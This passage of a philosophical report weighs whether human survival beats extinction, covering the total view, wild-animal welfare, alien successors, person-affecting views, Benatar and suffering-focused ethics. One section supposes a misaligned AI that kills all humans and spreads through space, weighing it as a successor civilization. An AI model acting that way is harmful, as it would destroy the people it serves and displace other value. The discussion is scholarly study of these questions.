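On the total view, all of these lives go into one sum, so the largest group can decide the result even if each of its members counts for very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a world with people has 10 billion people at +50 each, 100 billion farmed animals at −2 each, and 10 trillion wild animals, while a world without people has 14 trillion wild animals and no farmed animals. Whether human survival is good then depends on the value of a wild animal's life.

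| Value of one wild life | F (billions) | B (billions) | F − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 1,300 | 1,400 | −100 |
| 0 | 300 | 0 | +300 |
| −0.1 | −700 | −1,400 | +700 |

Survival is bad in this example if a wild life is worth more than +0.075, which is 0.15 percent of a human life. The table also shows that the better we think wild lives are, the weaker the case for human survival becomes. If Horta is right, the loss of wildlife is an unintended benefit of human activity. Veit and Browning mention Tomasik's argument about the possible moral benefits of destroying habitats as one of the radical proposals in this literature. Critics of humanity who point to both factory farms and vanishing wildlife need wild lives to be good for their second point to hold, at least if welfare is all that matters. Someone who values species for their own sake can object to the losses anyway.

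Mogensen observes that choosing between a large human population and a much larger animal one resembles a problem for the total view that Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*. For any population of people with excellent lives, the total view implies that some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. The barely good lives he described contain no suffering and nothing better than "muzak and potatoes", and in later work he imagined cows munching grass and lizards basking in the sun. Animals that flourish after human extinction might be a real case of such a population.

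The trade-off that leads to this conclusion is not absurd in itself. *Population Ethics*, a chapter on the website utilitarianism.net, notes that almost everyone would prefer a world of eight billion people to a world with one person who is slightly happier than average. The total view allows such trades at any scale. A defender of the total view can accept the conclusion and still deny that it favours extinction. Human lives may be better than a simple tally suggests, since people have art, science and control over their own lives, and about 84 percent of respondents in one international survey called themselves very or quite happy, though such reports may be exaggerated. Views that count a new life as an improvement only above some positive level of welfare avoid the conclusion, because they treat most barely good animal lives as a loss.

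### Two kinds of welfare

Another way out is to keep the total view but stop measuring welfare with a single number. Drawing on recent work by the philosophers Thomas and Nebel, Mogensen represents each life's welfare as a pair (a, b), where a measures higher goods, such as autonomy or understanding, and b measures simpler pleasures and pains. The a's and b's are added up separately across a population. The population with the larger total of a is better, and the totals of b matter only if the totals of a are equal, just as the second letters of two words affect their alphabetical order only when the first letters match. Mogensen calls this *lexical total utilitarianism*.

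Ten billion people at (100, 0) each have a total of (10¹², 0), and a billion billion animals at (0, 1) each have a total of (0, 10¹⁸). The people's total is better however many animals are added, because adding animals never increases the first number, so the repugnant conclusion no longer follows.

The same rule applies to bad lives. Most people would accept that enough miserable lives can outweigh any number of good ones, which Mogensen calls the *negative balancing principle*. Lexical total utilitarianism implies that this principle is false. If a broiler's life is (0, −1), the total for one good human life and any number of broilers has a positive a, so it is better than an empty world. In the invented example, survival is better in all three rows of the table if the people's +50 consists of higher goods and everything else is of the lower kind.

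This result depends on animals scoring exactly zero on higher goods and on their suffering counting only in the second number. If elephants or dolphins have some share of the higher goods, a world without people also has a positive first number, and how many animals there are matters again. If severe agony counts in the first number, animals that suffer it could outweigh the people, though mildly unhappy animals could not. Mogensen applies the idea only to lives that are slightly bad, and says only that it is not altogether unreasonable to think many intensively farmed animals have such lives.

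The strict rule also has an implication as hard to accept as the one it avoids. A tiny amount of higher good, such as one person's brief enjoyment of a poem, would outweigh the suffering of any number of slightly miserable chickens. Nebel's revised ordering partly avoids this by letting a difference in a decide the comparison only if it exceeds some threshold. Smaller differences are weighed against b at a fixed rate. A human future with billions of good lives would easily exceed a modest threshold, so the revision hardly affects the comparison with extinction, though it would matter if survival meant a few thousand people barely getting by.

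### The end of the biosphere

The Sun is slowly brightening and will destroy the biosphere in roughly a billion years unless a technological civilization prevents it. So there might be more wild animals over all time if humanity survives, even though there are fewer now than there would be without people.

Suppose that people held wildlife at 60 percent of its natural level. Over a billion years, the biosphere would lose the equivalent of 400 million years at its natural level. If people then kept the biosphere going at the same reduced level after it would otherwise have ended, they would make up the loss in about 670 million years. Any time after that would be a gain if the animals' lives were good. If their lives were bad, prolonging the biosphere would harm animals more than anything else humanity did.

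Thorstad's point about background risk applies here, since a humanity that faces a substantial risk in every century will not last long enough to deal with the Sun or to suppress wildlife for a billion years. Most species would then have ample time to recover. The futures that matter most for animals are therefore those in which humanity survives for a very long time, and people might then do more than preserve life on Earth. Tomasik fears that they will introduce wildlife to other planets, or simulate it in enough detail that the animals are sentient, without much thought for how the animals fare. This could make the animal part of F many times larger, but its sign would remain uncertain.

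### Another species

A species that evolved later might also protect the biosphere, or settle space in our place. This is more likely if a pandemic kills all humans, because most animals would probably survive, though our closest relatives would be at greater risk than, say, parrots.

Intelligence would have plenty of time to evolve again. The dinosaurs went extinct about 66 million years ago, and a billion years is about fifteen times as long. But the fact that intelligence evolved once is poor evidence that it would do so again, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it evolved, however rare such planets are. The chance could be close to one or close to zero, and Earth's history does little to narrow it down.

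Mogensen describes one reason for preferring ourselves to such a replacement. Human values are no doubt badly mistaken in various ways, but they may still be a better starting point than the indifference of nature or the values of some unknown species, neither of which inspires much confidence. On this view, what matters is whether values change for good reasons, not whether our descendants look like us.

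### Other civilizations

Aliens might also settle the space that humanity would otherwise have used. Riché's series *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (2025) considers how much difference humanity makes if they do. It combines two hypotheses. The first is that other spacefaring civilizations would eventually claim most of the resources that ours would have claimed. The second is that they would produce about as much value per unit of resources as we would. If both are true, our survival adds little to the long-run value of the universe.

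The calculation is short. Let q be the share of humanity's future resources that a successor would use, and let v be the value it would create per unit, relative to ours. Leaving animals aside, B = q·v·F, so

F − B = (1 − q·v)·F

Riché estimates q at 84 percent or more and uses 90 percent as a cautious guess for v. If F is 100:

| Successor | q | v | B | F − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0 | +100 |
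| Riché's estimates | 0.84 | 0.9 | 75.6 | +24.4 |
| Somewhat better than us | 0.84 | 1.3 | 109.2 | −9.2 |
| Harmful | 0.84 | −0.5 | −42 | +142 |

On Riché's figures, averting extinction loses about three quarters of its long-run value once possible successors are counted. It becomes bad if successors would do more than about 19 percent better than we would (v > 1/0.84), and more valuable than it would be without them if they would do harm. If F were negative and successors would do about as badly as we would, the same factor would shrink the harm of surviving.

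The estimate for q depends on a disputed view about how to make decisions. Under causal decision theory, only what an act causes matters. Under evidential decision theory, what the act is evidence for also matters, including what exact copies of the agent do elsewhere in a very large universe. A universe crowded with civilizations contains far more copies of us than an almost empty one. If we choose as though we were choosing for all of them, most of the consequences occur in crowded universes, where other civilizations would take our place. Riché's figure of 84 percent depends on some version of this reasoning, or at least on the assumption that we control our exact copies. It is not an estimate of the probability that aliens live nearby. Someone who cares only about what their own act causes has much less reason to accept it.

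The estimate for v comes mostly from our ignorance of what any civilization would do with a galaxy, which makes the expected values of different civilizations nearly equal. *Parfit Singer Aliens* contains a similar argument. Someone who cares morally about cows, octopuses and shrimp can hardly exclude advanced aliens, and without data on aliens, the sensible guess is that humans are about average.

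Riché also lists reasons to expect human and alien civilizations to differ in value. Humans seem unusually compassionate among Earth's animals, and we are certainly sentient, whereas an alien civilization might not be. But conflicts involving humans might threaten the things we value, and we are probably biased in our own favour. If moral values don't converge, a human future is also more likely than an alien one to realize what we consider good. This last reason is stronger for people who think morality depends on human attitudes than for those who think any careful reasoner would discover the same truths.

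Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue for a positive F on the grounds that agents with power will more often aim at what we would value after reflection than at its opposite. If that holds for reflective agents in general, it holds for aliens and for any species that evolves after us, and v should be fairly close to 1. If it holds only because of something peculiar to humans, v is lower, but anyone defending a positive F then has to explain what that peculiarity is and why it will last.

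### An AI that outlives us

An artificial intelligence that killed everyone and survived would also be a successor. Riché was asked whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much like letting other civilizations take over, and replied that it would not. We can guess that aliens are like us on average because they and we are both civilizations that evolved and became able to settle space. A misaligned AI is not such a civilization, so the guess doesn't extend to it.

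Riché counts an AI takeover that the AI survives as "no extinction" because a civilization from Earth lives on. If humans are dead, however, whatever the AI does belongs in B. If the AI spreads through space and creates nothing of value, and there are no aliens, the outcome is worth zero, the same as an empty universe. On Riché's estimates, it is much worse than extinction by pandemic, because the AI takes resources that other civilizations would have turned into 75.6 units of value. B therefore depends on what kills us, since a pandemic leaves the animals, the chance that another species succeeds us, and any aliens there are, while a surviving AI could displace all of them.

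An AI successor need not be worthless, though. Mogensen notes that digital minds might make extremely good or extremely bad contributions to the future, because they would be easy to copy and could have kinds of experience that biological minds cannot. In an interview that Qureshi and Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he argued that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral consideration. If it is not necessary, a civilization of unconscious machines might have value in its own right, and v would not automatically be zero. He also considered arguments that could make human extinction seem desirable, and concluded that we should remain committed to humanity's survival.

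The possibility that successors make averting extinction harmful in the long run matters more than the loss of three quarters of its value. Estimates of the number of future lives run from 10¹⁴ to 10³⁶, and a quarter of 10³⁶ is still enormous. The reduction matters in practice mainly when comparing averting extinction with improving our future if we survive, since making our own civilization better is worth just as much whether or not others exist. If q is high, v only has to be a little above 1 for averting extinction to be harmful, and nobody has good enough evidence about successors to rule this out. But that lack of evidence also gives no reason to expect them to be better than us, and if v is at most 1 and F is positive, survival is still the better outcome.

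## Person-affecting views, existing people and people not yet born

Most of the value in the estimates so far comes from lives that have not begun, whether human, animal or alien. On person-affecting views, these lives either do not count or count differently. But extinction in the near future would also kill everyone alive, which would be bad on nearly any moral view.

### Everyone alive today

Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated what preventing those deaths is worth without counting future generations. He used a population of 7.6 billion, an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis assumed a 1 percent risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, or one in ten thousand each year. He also assumed, following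 Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work on biosecurity, that spending $1 billion a year would cut this risk by a hundredth.

Multiplying 247 billion by 0.0001 and by 0.01 gives 247,000 years of life per billion dollars, or about $4,000 per year. Lewis used ranges instead of single numbers and got about 330,000 years, or about $3,000 per year. His model's cost per year of life ranges from $1,500 to $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. The mean is higher than $3,000 because it averages the cost over many possible cases, including some where the money achieves little and the cost per year is very high.

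That is about ninety times Thorstad's benchmark of $100 per year of life for the best global health charities. Lewis concludes that reducing extinction risk is unlikely to be the most cost-effective option on a person-affecting view, but that it compares well with what rich countries pay for additional health care. Thorstad's corrections hardly affect this estimate, because Lewis counts only the lives of the present generation.

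The result depends heavily on the assumed risk. If the risk were 20 percent per century and the same money still cut it by a hundredth, the mean cost would fall to about $460. One commenter on Lewis's post assumed a 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within fifty years and that a billion dollars of safety research would cut this chance by a hundredth, which gives $125 per life saved. Another noted that the same efforts would prevent some disasters that kill hundreds of millions without causing extinction, which might raise the benefit tenfold. People who accept these figures could think reducing extinction risk is an excellent use of money even if they place no value on future lives.

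Which people the view counts also matters. If only those alive now matter, spending the same billion ten years later is worth less, because some of them will have died and the people born since don't count. Other views count everyone who will exist whatever we do. On those views, planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer can harm people who aren't alive yet. But small changes in what people do alter who meets whom and when they conceive, so almost no particular person a thousand years from now will exist whatever we do. Lewis thinks people with person-affecting sympathies would rather find some answer to this than accept that a long enough delay makes the bomb harmless.

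The strongest objection in the comments was that the calculation leaves out animals. If farmed and wild animals have bad lives on average, a catastrophe that killed them too might prevent enough suffering to outweigh the harm of the human deaths. Lewis replied that farming may reduce the total number of animals because it destroys so much wild habitat. In that case, he argued, human extinction followed by a hundred million years of wildlife would look bad to anyone who wants to prevent miserable lives. He conceded that such estimates could easily change sign. His figure therefore covers only the value of preventing human deaths and is not a full estimate of F − B.

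### Longer lives and faster AI

Someone who cares only about existing people may also accept a large risk of extinction for their sake. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, he assumes that new medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

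(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. If successful AI extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33 percent. In the notation of this report, launching lowers S but raises F by so much that the expected value for existing people goes up.

Bostrom does not recommend launching at a risk of 97 percent, because people could wait while safety research made the AI less dangerous. But some of those who would have benefited die during the wait. In one model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, an initial risk of 20 percent justifies a delay of about eight months, and one of 50 percent justifies about nine years. Aversion to risk generally lengthens the delay, and discounting later years of life can lengthen it dramatically. If safety never improves and the risk is 50 percent, a 3 percent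 annual discount rate changes the recommendation from launching immediately to never launching.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that hardly anyone would accept a large chance of universal death in exchange for a thousand-year life. People also care about future generations, a concern Bostrom leaves for later work. Haggstrom thinks no one should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

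Haggstrom's objection about preferences applies even on a person-affecting view. If people alive today want humanity to continue, extinction frustrates that wish as well as killing them, and a count of life-years leaves this out. But when the risk is low, the wish would have to be very strong to reverse Bostrom's comparison. If extinction is bad only because it kills the people alive, it is bad in the same way as the ordinary deaths they would otherwise die.

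### Whether happy lives count for nothing

Many people with person-affecting sympathies also care about future lives that would be miserable. The *procreation asymmetry* is the view that adding a life not worth living makes the world worse, while adding a life worth living does not make it better. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, describes as common sense a version on which we have a reason not to create someone who would be miserable, but no reason to create someone merely because they would be happy.

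The philosopher Nils Holtug argued that the asymmetry favours extinction. He imagines the last few people on Earth deciding whether to have children. If they have none, humanity ends without anybody being killed. If they have children, billions of people will eventually live, and a few of them will surely be miserable. Under the asymmetry, that misery is a reason not to have children, while the happiness of everyone else gives no reason to have them.

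Suppose a thousand people would come after us, 990 with lives worth +50 each and ten with lives worth −20 each. On Holtug's reasoning, the happy 990 contribute zero and the other ten contribute a total of −200, so it would be better if nobody came after us. The conclusion would be the same with even one miserable person among a trillion happy ones.

Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, replies that this argument misunderstands the kind of neutrality the asymmetry gives to happy lives. It assumes that a bad thing combined with a neutral thing must be bad, which Johann Frick calls the *decomposition principle*. Adding zero to a negative number does leave it negative, but the neutrality of a happy life cannot work like a zero.

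Suppose Afryea has a life worth 5, and we might add Beom-seok with a life worth either 5 or 6. If adding a happy life left the value of the world exactly the same, both worlds with Beom-seok would be exactly as good as the world with Afryea alone, so they would be equally good. But they contain the same people, and the world where Beom-seok's life is worth 6 is better for him and worse for nobody. Anyone who thinks adding happy lives is neutral therefore has to mean that the world with the added life is neither better than, nor worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without it.

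The philosopher John Broome showed that this weaker kind of neutrality has a surprising consequence.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | – |
| Unequal pair | 5 | 1 |
| Equal pair | 4 | 4 |

The equal pair is better than the unequal pair, because the same two people have more total welfare (8 instead of 6) and share it equally. If the equal pair were worse than Afryea alone, then the unequal pair, which is worse still, would also be worse than Afryea alone. But the unequal pair only adds a life worth living, so by neutrality it cannot be worse. The equal pair is therefore not worse than Afryea alone.

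Yet compared with Afryea existing alone, the equal pair gives Afryea one unit less welfare, which is bad, and adds Beom-seok with a good life, which is supposedly neutral. Together these changes are not bad. Broome calls this kind of neutrality *greedy* because it is "able to swallow up bad things and neutralize them".

Broome finds the decomposition principle compelling and rejects neutrality, while Frick and several others keep neutrality and reject the principle. Holtug's argument needs both, so it fails if we reject either. To keep the argument, we would have to reject something else in the derivation, such as the claim that the equal pair is better than the unequal one, or the assumption that "better than" is transitive.

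Frick has since tried another way to avoid the contradiction, by letting the value of an outcome depend on which alternatives are available. He thinks that when all three outcomes are available, the unequal pair is worse than Afryea alone because it treats Beom-seok unjustly, since someone could have chosen the equal pair instead. The equal pair can then be worse than Afryea alone without contradiction. Mogensen answers that the three outcomes might come about naturally, with nobody choosing among them, and that it is hard to see why the equal pair should be worse only when somebody can choose. But if Frick is right, Holtug's argument might regain some force, since the last people on Earth do have a choice.

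A variation on Broome's case applies directly to futures that contain both happy and miserable people.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | – | – |
| Two barely good lives added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bad and one good life added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Adding Beom-seok with a bad life and Csaba with a good one is plausibly better than adding both with barely good lives, because Csaba gains four units and Beom-seok loses only two. Neutrality implies that the world with only Afryea is not better than the world where Beom-seok and Csaba both have barely good lives. So the world with only Afryea is also not better than the world where Csaba's life is good and Beom-seok's is not worth living.

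The same reasoning applies to the thousand descendants. Their total welfare is 49,300, whereas it would be 1,000 if each of them lived at +1. Anyone who ranks outcomes with the same people by total welfare therefore thinks the first outcome is better. Adding a thousand lives at +1 is not worse than adding nobody, so adding the descendants is not worse either.

If the descendants' total welfare were negative, the asymmetry would favour extinction. Suppose 500 of them had lives worth +10 and 500 had lives worth −20, for a total of −5,000. It would be better if all thousand lived at −1, and adding a thousand people at −1 is clearly worse than adding nobody. On these assumptions, the asymmetry and the total view both favour extinction only when the total is negative. When it is positive, the total view favours survival and the asymmetry gives no verdict. People who think a little misery matters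 more than a great deal of happiness will not rank outcomes containing the same people by total welfare, and they will favour extinction even at some positive totals.

### When neutrality cancels the good things

Greedy neutrality makes it difficult for defenders of the asymmetry to find some other reason to think survival is better, such as the value of humanity itself, because such neutrality can also cancel good things. Mogensen shows how by changing Broome's numbers.

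| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | – |
| Afryea gains, Beom-seok added | 6 | 1 |
| Equal pair | 5 | 5 |

The equal pair is not better than Afryea alone, because it only adds a happy life. It is better than the outcome in which Afryea gains, because the total is 10 instead of 7 and the two share it equally. If the outcome in which Afryea gains were better than Afryea alone, the equal pair would be too. So that outcome cannot be better than Afryea alone, even though Afryea is better off in it and the only other change is supposedly neutral.

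Mogensen concludes that neutrality could conceivably cancel whatever values count in favour of survival, even if every future life is well worth living. The same reasoning applies to the deaths that Lewis counted. Suppose that averting extinction gives each of eight billion living people thirty more good years, and that a hundred billion happy people are born afterwards. In a second history with the same people, the present generation is no better off than if it had died, but each of the hundred billion has a life worth ten units more. If a good year is worth one unit, the present generation loses 240 billion units and its successors gain a trillion, so the second history is better than the first on total welfare. By neutrality, though, the second history is not better than extinction, because it only adds happy lives. The first history, in which we survive and prosper, is therefore not better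 than extinction either.

The argument only compares how good the outcomes would be, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could bring this imagined history about. The conclusion is very hard to believe. If saving eight billion lives is an improvement when nobody is born afterwards, it should still be an improvement when happy people are born afterwards. Broome raises a related complaint against neutrality in general. Neutrality is appealing because it seems to let us ignore changes in population size when we decide what to do, but if added lives can cancel other gains and losses, we can hardly ever ignore those changes.

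Lewis avoids this problem by not counting future people at all. That keeps his figure of $9,200 per year of life, but it brings back the earlier difficulty. If Beom-seok has not yet been born, then on this view a life worth 5 and a life worth 6 for him are equally good, even when we are certain that he will be born. A person-affecting view that makes saving existing people straightforwardly good therefore tends to be indifferent to how well future lives go. If a view avoids this indifference through greedy neutrality, it is hard to show on that view that saving everyone alive makes the outcome better.

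### Which people, and with what prospects

A different question is how to compare futures that contain different people. Suppose one policy leads to a century in which a billion people have lives worth 40, and another leads to a century in which a billion other people have lives worth 50. On a *narrow* person-affecting view, the second century is not better, because the people in it would not otherwise have existed, so it is not better for anybody. Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and it affects nearly every decision with distant consequences.

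On a *wide* person-affecting view, it is better for someone with a good life to come into existence than for someone else with a less good life to do so. So the second century is better by ten units per person, even though the two centuries contain entirely different people. Wide views can still deny that either century is better than one with nobody in it.

On the total view, most of the value of raising S, the survival probability in the first section's formula, comes from the lives that survival adds. Wide views give those lives little or no positive weight. Raising F, the expected value of the future given survival, can be nearly as valuable on wide views as on the total view, because it replaces worse lives with better ones. Someone who holds a wide view therefore has reason to work on how well the future goes if people survive, and much less reason to make survival more likely.

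Wide views also make greedy neutrality harder to accept. They count two outcomes as equally good if both contain the same number of people at each level of welfare, whoever those people are. Given that premise, neutrality conflicts with the wish to prevent miserable lives. In the table below, Dana is a fourth possible person.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beom-seok is miserable | 5 | −2 | – | – |
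| Csaba and Dana are happy | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Beom-seok and Csaba are happy | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Beom-seok is miserable, Csaba very happy | 5 | −2 | 7 | – |

The outcome with Csaba and Dana happy is exactly as good as the one with Beom-seok and Csaba happy, since only the identities differ. The outcome with Beom-seok miserable and Csaba very happy is slightly better than both, because its total is 10 instead of 9. But by neutrality, it is not better than the outcome with Beom-seok miserable and nobody else added. So the outcome with Csaba and Dana happy is not better than the one with only Beom-seok, miserable, which means that preventing a miserable life and creating two happy ones would be no improvement. This result is especially awkward for defenders of the asymmetry, which began from the conviction that preventing miserable lives is good.

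Uncertainty raises a further problem, because no one can know in advance how a child's life will go. Suppose a child has a 99 percent chance of a life worth +50 and a 1 percent chance of a life worth −20. If happiness counted for nothing, the expected value of having the child would be −0.2, and every birth would be a bad gamble. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has worked on combining the asymmetry with uncertainty without reaching that conclusion. On views of the kind he describes, possible happiness can offset possible misery but never gives a reason to have the child. His approach reduces choices under uncertainty to choices without it, so the choice to have this child is linked to the choice to have a hundred children, one of whom will be miserable.

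Applied to humanity, this means that a small chance of a terrible future need not make survival bad if the good futures are good enough to offset it. If they are not, survival is a bad gamble for the same reason that having a child who would probably be miserable is. Thomas leaves open whether such a theory ranks outcomes or only determines what we ought to do. If it does only the latter, it can permit the last people on Earth to have children, or not to, without implying anything about whether F is greater than B.

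### Benatar

David Benatar goes further than the asymmetry, claiming that coming into existence is always a harm, even for people with very happy lives. He concludes that it would be better if there were no more people, and indeed no more conscious life. He argues from an asymmetry between pain and pleasure within a single life. When someone never exists, the absence of their pain is good, but the absence of their pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. Existing therefore has the disadvantage of pain and no advantage over never existing. Since every actual life contains some pain, each is worse for the person than never having lived.

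Mogensen asks whether Benatar's conclusion follows from his claims about pain and pleasure, setting aside whether those claims are true. Mogensen compares three possibilities for Csaba, who might live through two periods.

| Possibility | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Csaba never exists | – | – |
| Mild pleasure throughout | 1 | 1 |
| Bliss, then mild pain | 5 | −1 |

On Benatar's view, a life of bliss followed by mild pain is worse for Csaba than never existing. But Benatar also says that a life without pain is neither a harm nor a benefit, so the life of mild pleasure is no worse than never existing. The life of bliss followed by mild pain is plausibly better for Csaba than the life of mild pleasure, since its greater happiness outweighs the pain. If so, it can't be worse for him than never existing, contrary to Benatar's view.

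Benatar's inference has the same gap as Holtug's. He assumes that bad pain and neutral pleasure must add up to something bad. But he has reason to reject this assumption, because on his account a painless life of constant bliss and a painless life of mild pleasure are both neutral. If neutral meant exactly as good as never existing, these two lives would be equally good for Csaba, although one is far happier. So the neutrality must be the greedy kind, which can cancel the badness of the pain.

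To keep his conclusion, Benatar could deny that it is ever better for someone to endure pain for greater happiness later. It would then be a mistake to accept a sore arm from a vaccination that lets one enjoy the next summer. Alternatively, he could deny that comparisons between lives can be combined with comparisons between living and never existing, but he would then need to explain why "better for Csaba" is not transitive across the two kinds of comparison.

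Benatar also argues that most lives are much worse than the people living them believe. Mogensen's objection does not affect this claim. If it is true, many lives that seem good are below the zero level, and the total welfare of future people may be negative. Even a defender of the asymmetry who accepts greedy neutrality would then have reason to think extinction better.

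## Suffering-focused views and the risk of astronomical suffering

The reply to Holtug assumed that enough happiness can make up for any given amount of misery. Suffering-focused views limit or reject that assumption. On *negative utilitarianism*, only suffering counts, so the best outcome is the one with the least suffering. On *weighted views*, happiness counts too, but suffering counts n times as much. On *threshold views*, happiness can make up for ordinary suffering, but no amount of happiness can make up for the worst kinds.

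According to Mogensen, few contemporary philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* disputes this, listing several academics who have endorsed something close to the view. One of them, J. W. N. Watkins, described himself as "sort of negative utilitarian".

### The weight at which the future turns negative

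Suppose a future contains H units of happiness and D units of suffering. On a view that gives suffering n times as much weight as happiness, the future's value is H − nD, which is negative when n is greater than H/D. For example, a future with ten times as much happiness as suffering has negative value if n is greater than ten.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's guess of forty to one covers only what agents do deliberately, and by-products can lower the ratio a great deal. In the illustrative future from earlier, agents spend 4 percent of their resources on good things, 0.1 percent on bad things and 95.9 percent on everything else. Suppose this last category produces no happiness, but produces one hundredth as much suffering per unit of resources as deliberate spending could. This future then contains 4 units of happiness and about 1.06 of suffering, so the turning point falls to about 3.8. The future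 is clearly good if happiness and suffering get equal weight, but bad on MacAskill's estimate that bads should get four to ten times the weight of goods.

Whether survival is better depends on F − B, not just on the sign of F, because B includes suffering too. Suppose survival brings 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, while extinction leaves wild animals with 10 of happiness and 15 of suffering. If suffering counts n times as much as happiness, F is negative when n exceeds 5, but F − B is 90 − 5n, which stays positive until n reaches 18. If extinction instead left 25 units of suffering, F − B would be 90 + 5n, and survival would look better the more weight suffering had.

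It also matters whether the extra weight on suffering applies to moments or to whole lives. Suppose someone's life contains 50 units of happiness and 8 of suffering. If every moment of suffering counts ten times, the life is worth −30, though the person may be very glad to be alive. If the extra weight applies only to lives that are bad overall, the life is worth +42. Someone who would accept an hour of pain only in return for ten hours of pleasure might conclude that the pain is ten times as intense as the pleasure, or that it matters ten times as much. Making both adjustments would count the same preference twice.

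### Suffering that nothing outweighs

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives a threshold view from two claims that many people find plausible. The first is that enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of happy lives. The second is that some number of lives of torture, say a million, would be worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

If one tortured life were no worse than a thousand slightly bad ones, then two tortured lives would be no worse than two thousand, and a million would be no worse than a billion. That contradicts the claim about torture, so one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. However large a happy population is, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh it. One tortured life is worse than all of those, so it also outweighs the happy population.

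The derivation assumes that we can rank any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking. Giving up the first assumption helps little, because a million tortured lives would still outweigh every happy population. Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion. One can avoid it by denying that enough slightly bad lives outweigh any happy population, as lexical total utilitarianism does, or by accepting that enough slightly bad lives are worse than a million lives of torture.

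The total view and most weighted views also imply, awkwardly, that a world with billions of tortured people and a vast enough number of others whose lives are barely worth living is better than a paradise. Giving extra weight to suffering only raises the number of those other people required.

Some defenders of threshold views appeal to Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. A few citizens leave when they find out. Mogensen thinks readers sympathize with the citizens who leave because the city wrongs the child, which is compatible with thinking that the city's happiness outweighs her misery. When he imagines instead that the child lives in a distant country, and that rescuing her would merely happen to destroy the city's happiness, he no longer has the same reaction.

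In 2022, one of five people who had set out to criticize Brauner and Grosse-Holz's paper gave a different argument: many people would not accept a week of the worst possible torture in return for any amount of happiness, and we should trust this refusal unless somebody has a good argument against it. The usual counterargument is that people accept a one-in-100-million chance of dying young for a modest benefit, so enough modest benefits can justify a death, and the same should be true of torture. The critic replied that death takes away something good, whereas torture adds something terrible and can be much worse. Utilitarianism does not require every pain to have a finite value that enough happiness can match.

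The happiness needed to make up for pain can rise continuously as the pain approaches a threshold, rather than jumping suddenly. Suppose, as an invented example, that making up for pain of intensity x takes x/(1 − x/10) units of happiness. Pain of intensity 5 then requires 10 units, intensity 9 requires 90, and intensity 9.9 requires 990. At intensity 10, no amount is enough. This view works like a weighted view whose weight on suffering, n, rises from 2 to 10 to 100 as the pain gets worse.

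Small probabilities are a harder problem for the view that no amount of happiness makes up for torture. People walk to the shops even though doing so very slightly raises the chance that someone will kidnap and torture them, and it is unclear how a pleasant walk could justify any increase in that chance. A defender can reply that people reason badly about tiny risks and that the walk is a mistake from a purely selfish point of view. But then the expected amount of extreme suffering decides nearly every comparison and happiness only breaks ties, so the view differs little from negative utilitarianism about the long-term future.

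Ignoring very small probabilities avoids this result only if extreme suffering is very improbable. If the threshold is a life of severe torture, someone will almost certainly cross it should humanity survive. Mogensen notes that one could set the threshold at suffering so extreme that we should doubt whether anyone will ever cross it. The threshold would then have little effect on whether survival is good.

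### Smart's weapon

The standard objection to negative utilitarianism is that it favours extinction. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, replied to Karl Popper's proposal to aim at "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. Negative utilitarianism would therefore make it the ruler's duty to use it, which Smart thought would be wicked. He conceded that Popper also had principles against tyranny and intolerance, but argued that anyone who took negative utilitarianism seriously would override them.

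Mogensen credits the philosopher Simon Knutsson with pointing out that this argument leaves out nonhuman creatures. Killing all humans would minimize human suffering, but it would minimize total suffering only if the remaining animals and other beings suffered less than everyone would have if humans had survived. Smart may have had a more destructive weapon in mind, since he calls its user a "world-exploder" and a saviour of the animals too. His argument is much stronger if the weapon destroys all sentient life, but then it is about the extinction of all sentient life rather than of humans alone.

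Knutsson (2019) argues mainly that traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, is just as vulnerable to this kind of objection. Suppose the present population and its descendants would have 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, and that someone could painlessly kill everyone and create replacements with 200 and 90. Happiness minus suffering would rise from 60 to 110, so killing and replacing everyone would be right under traditional utilitarianism. It would be wrong under negative utilitarianism, because suffering would rise from 40 to 90. Knutsson adds that killing to prevent something worse usually seems less objectionable than killing to create more happiness.

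This is a good reply to someone who rejects negative utilitarianism in favour of traditional utilitarianism, but not to someone who thinks people have a right not to be killed, since that person can reject both. The negative utilitarian's ranking of outcomes also remains strange. If an asteroid painlessly ended all sentient life, nobody would have done anything wrong, but a negative utilitarian would still have to count it as an improvement, even if every life it ended were nearly perfect.

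### How suffering could become astronomical

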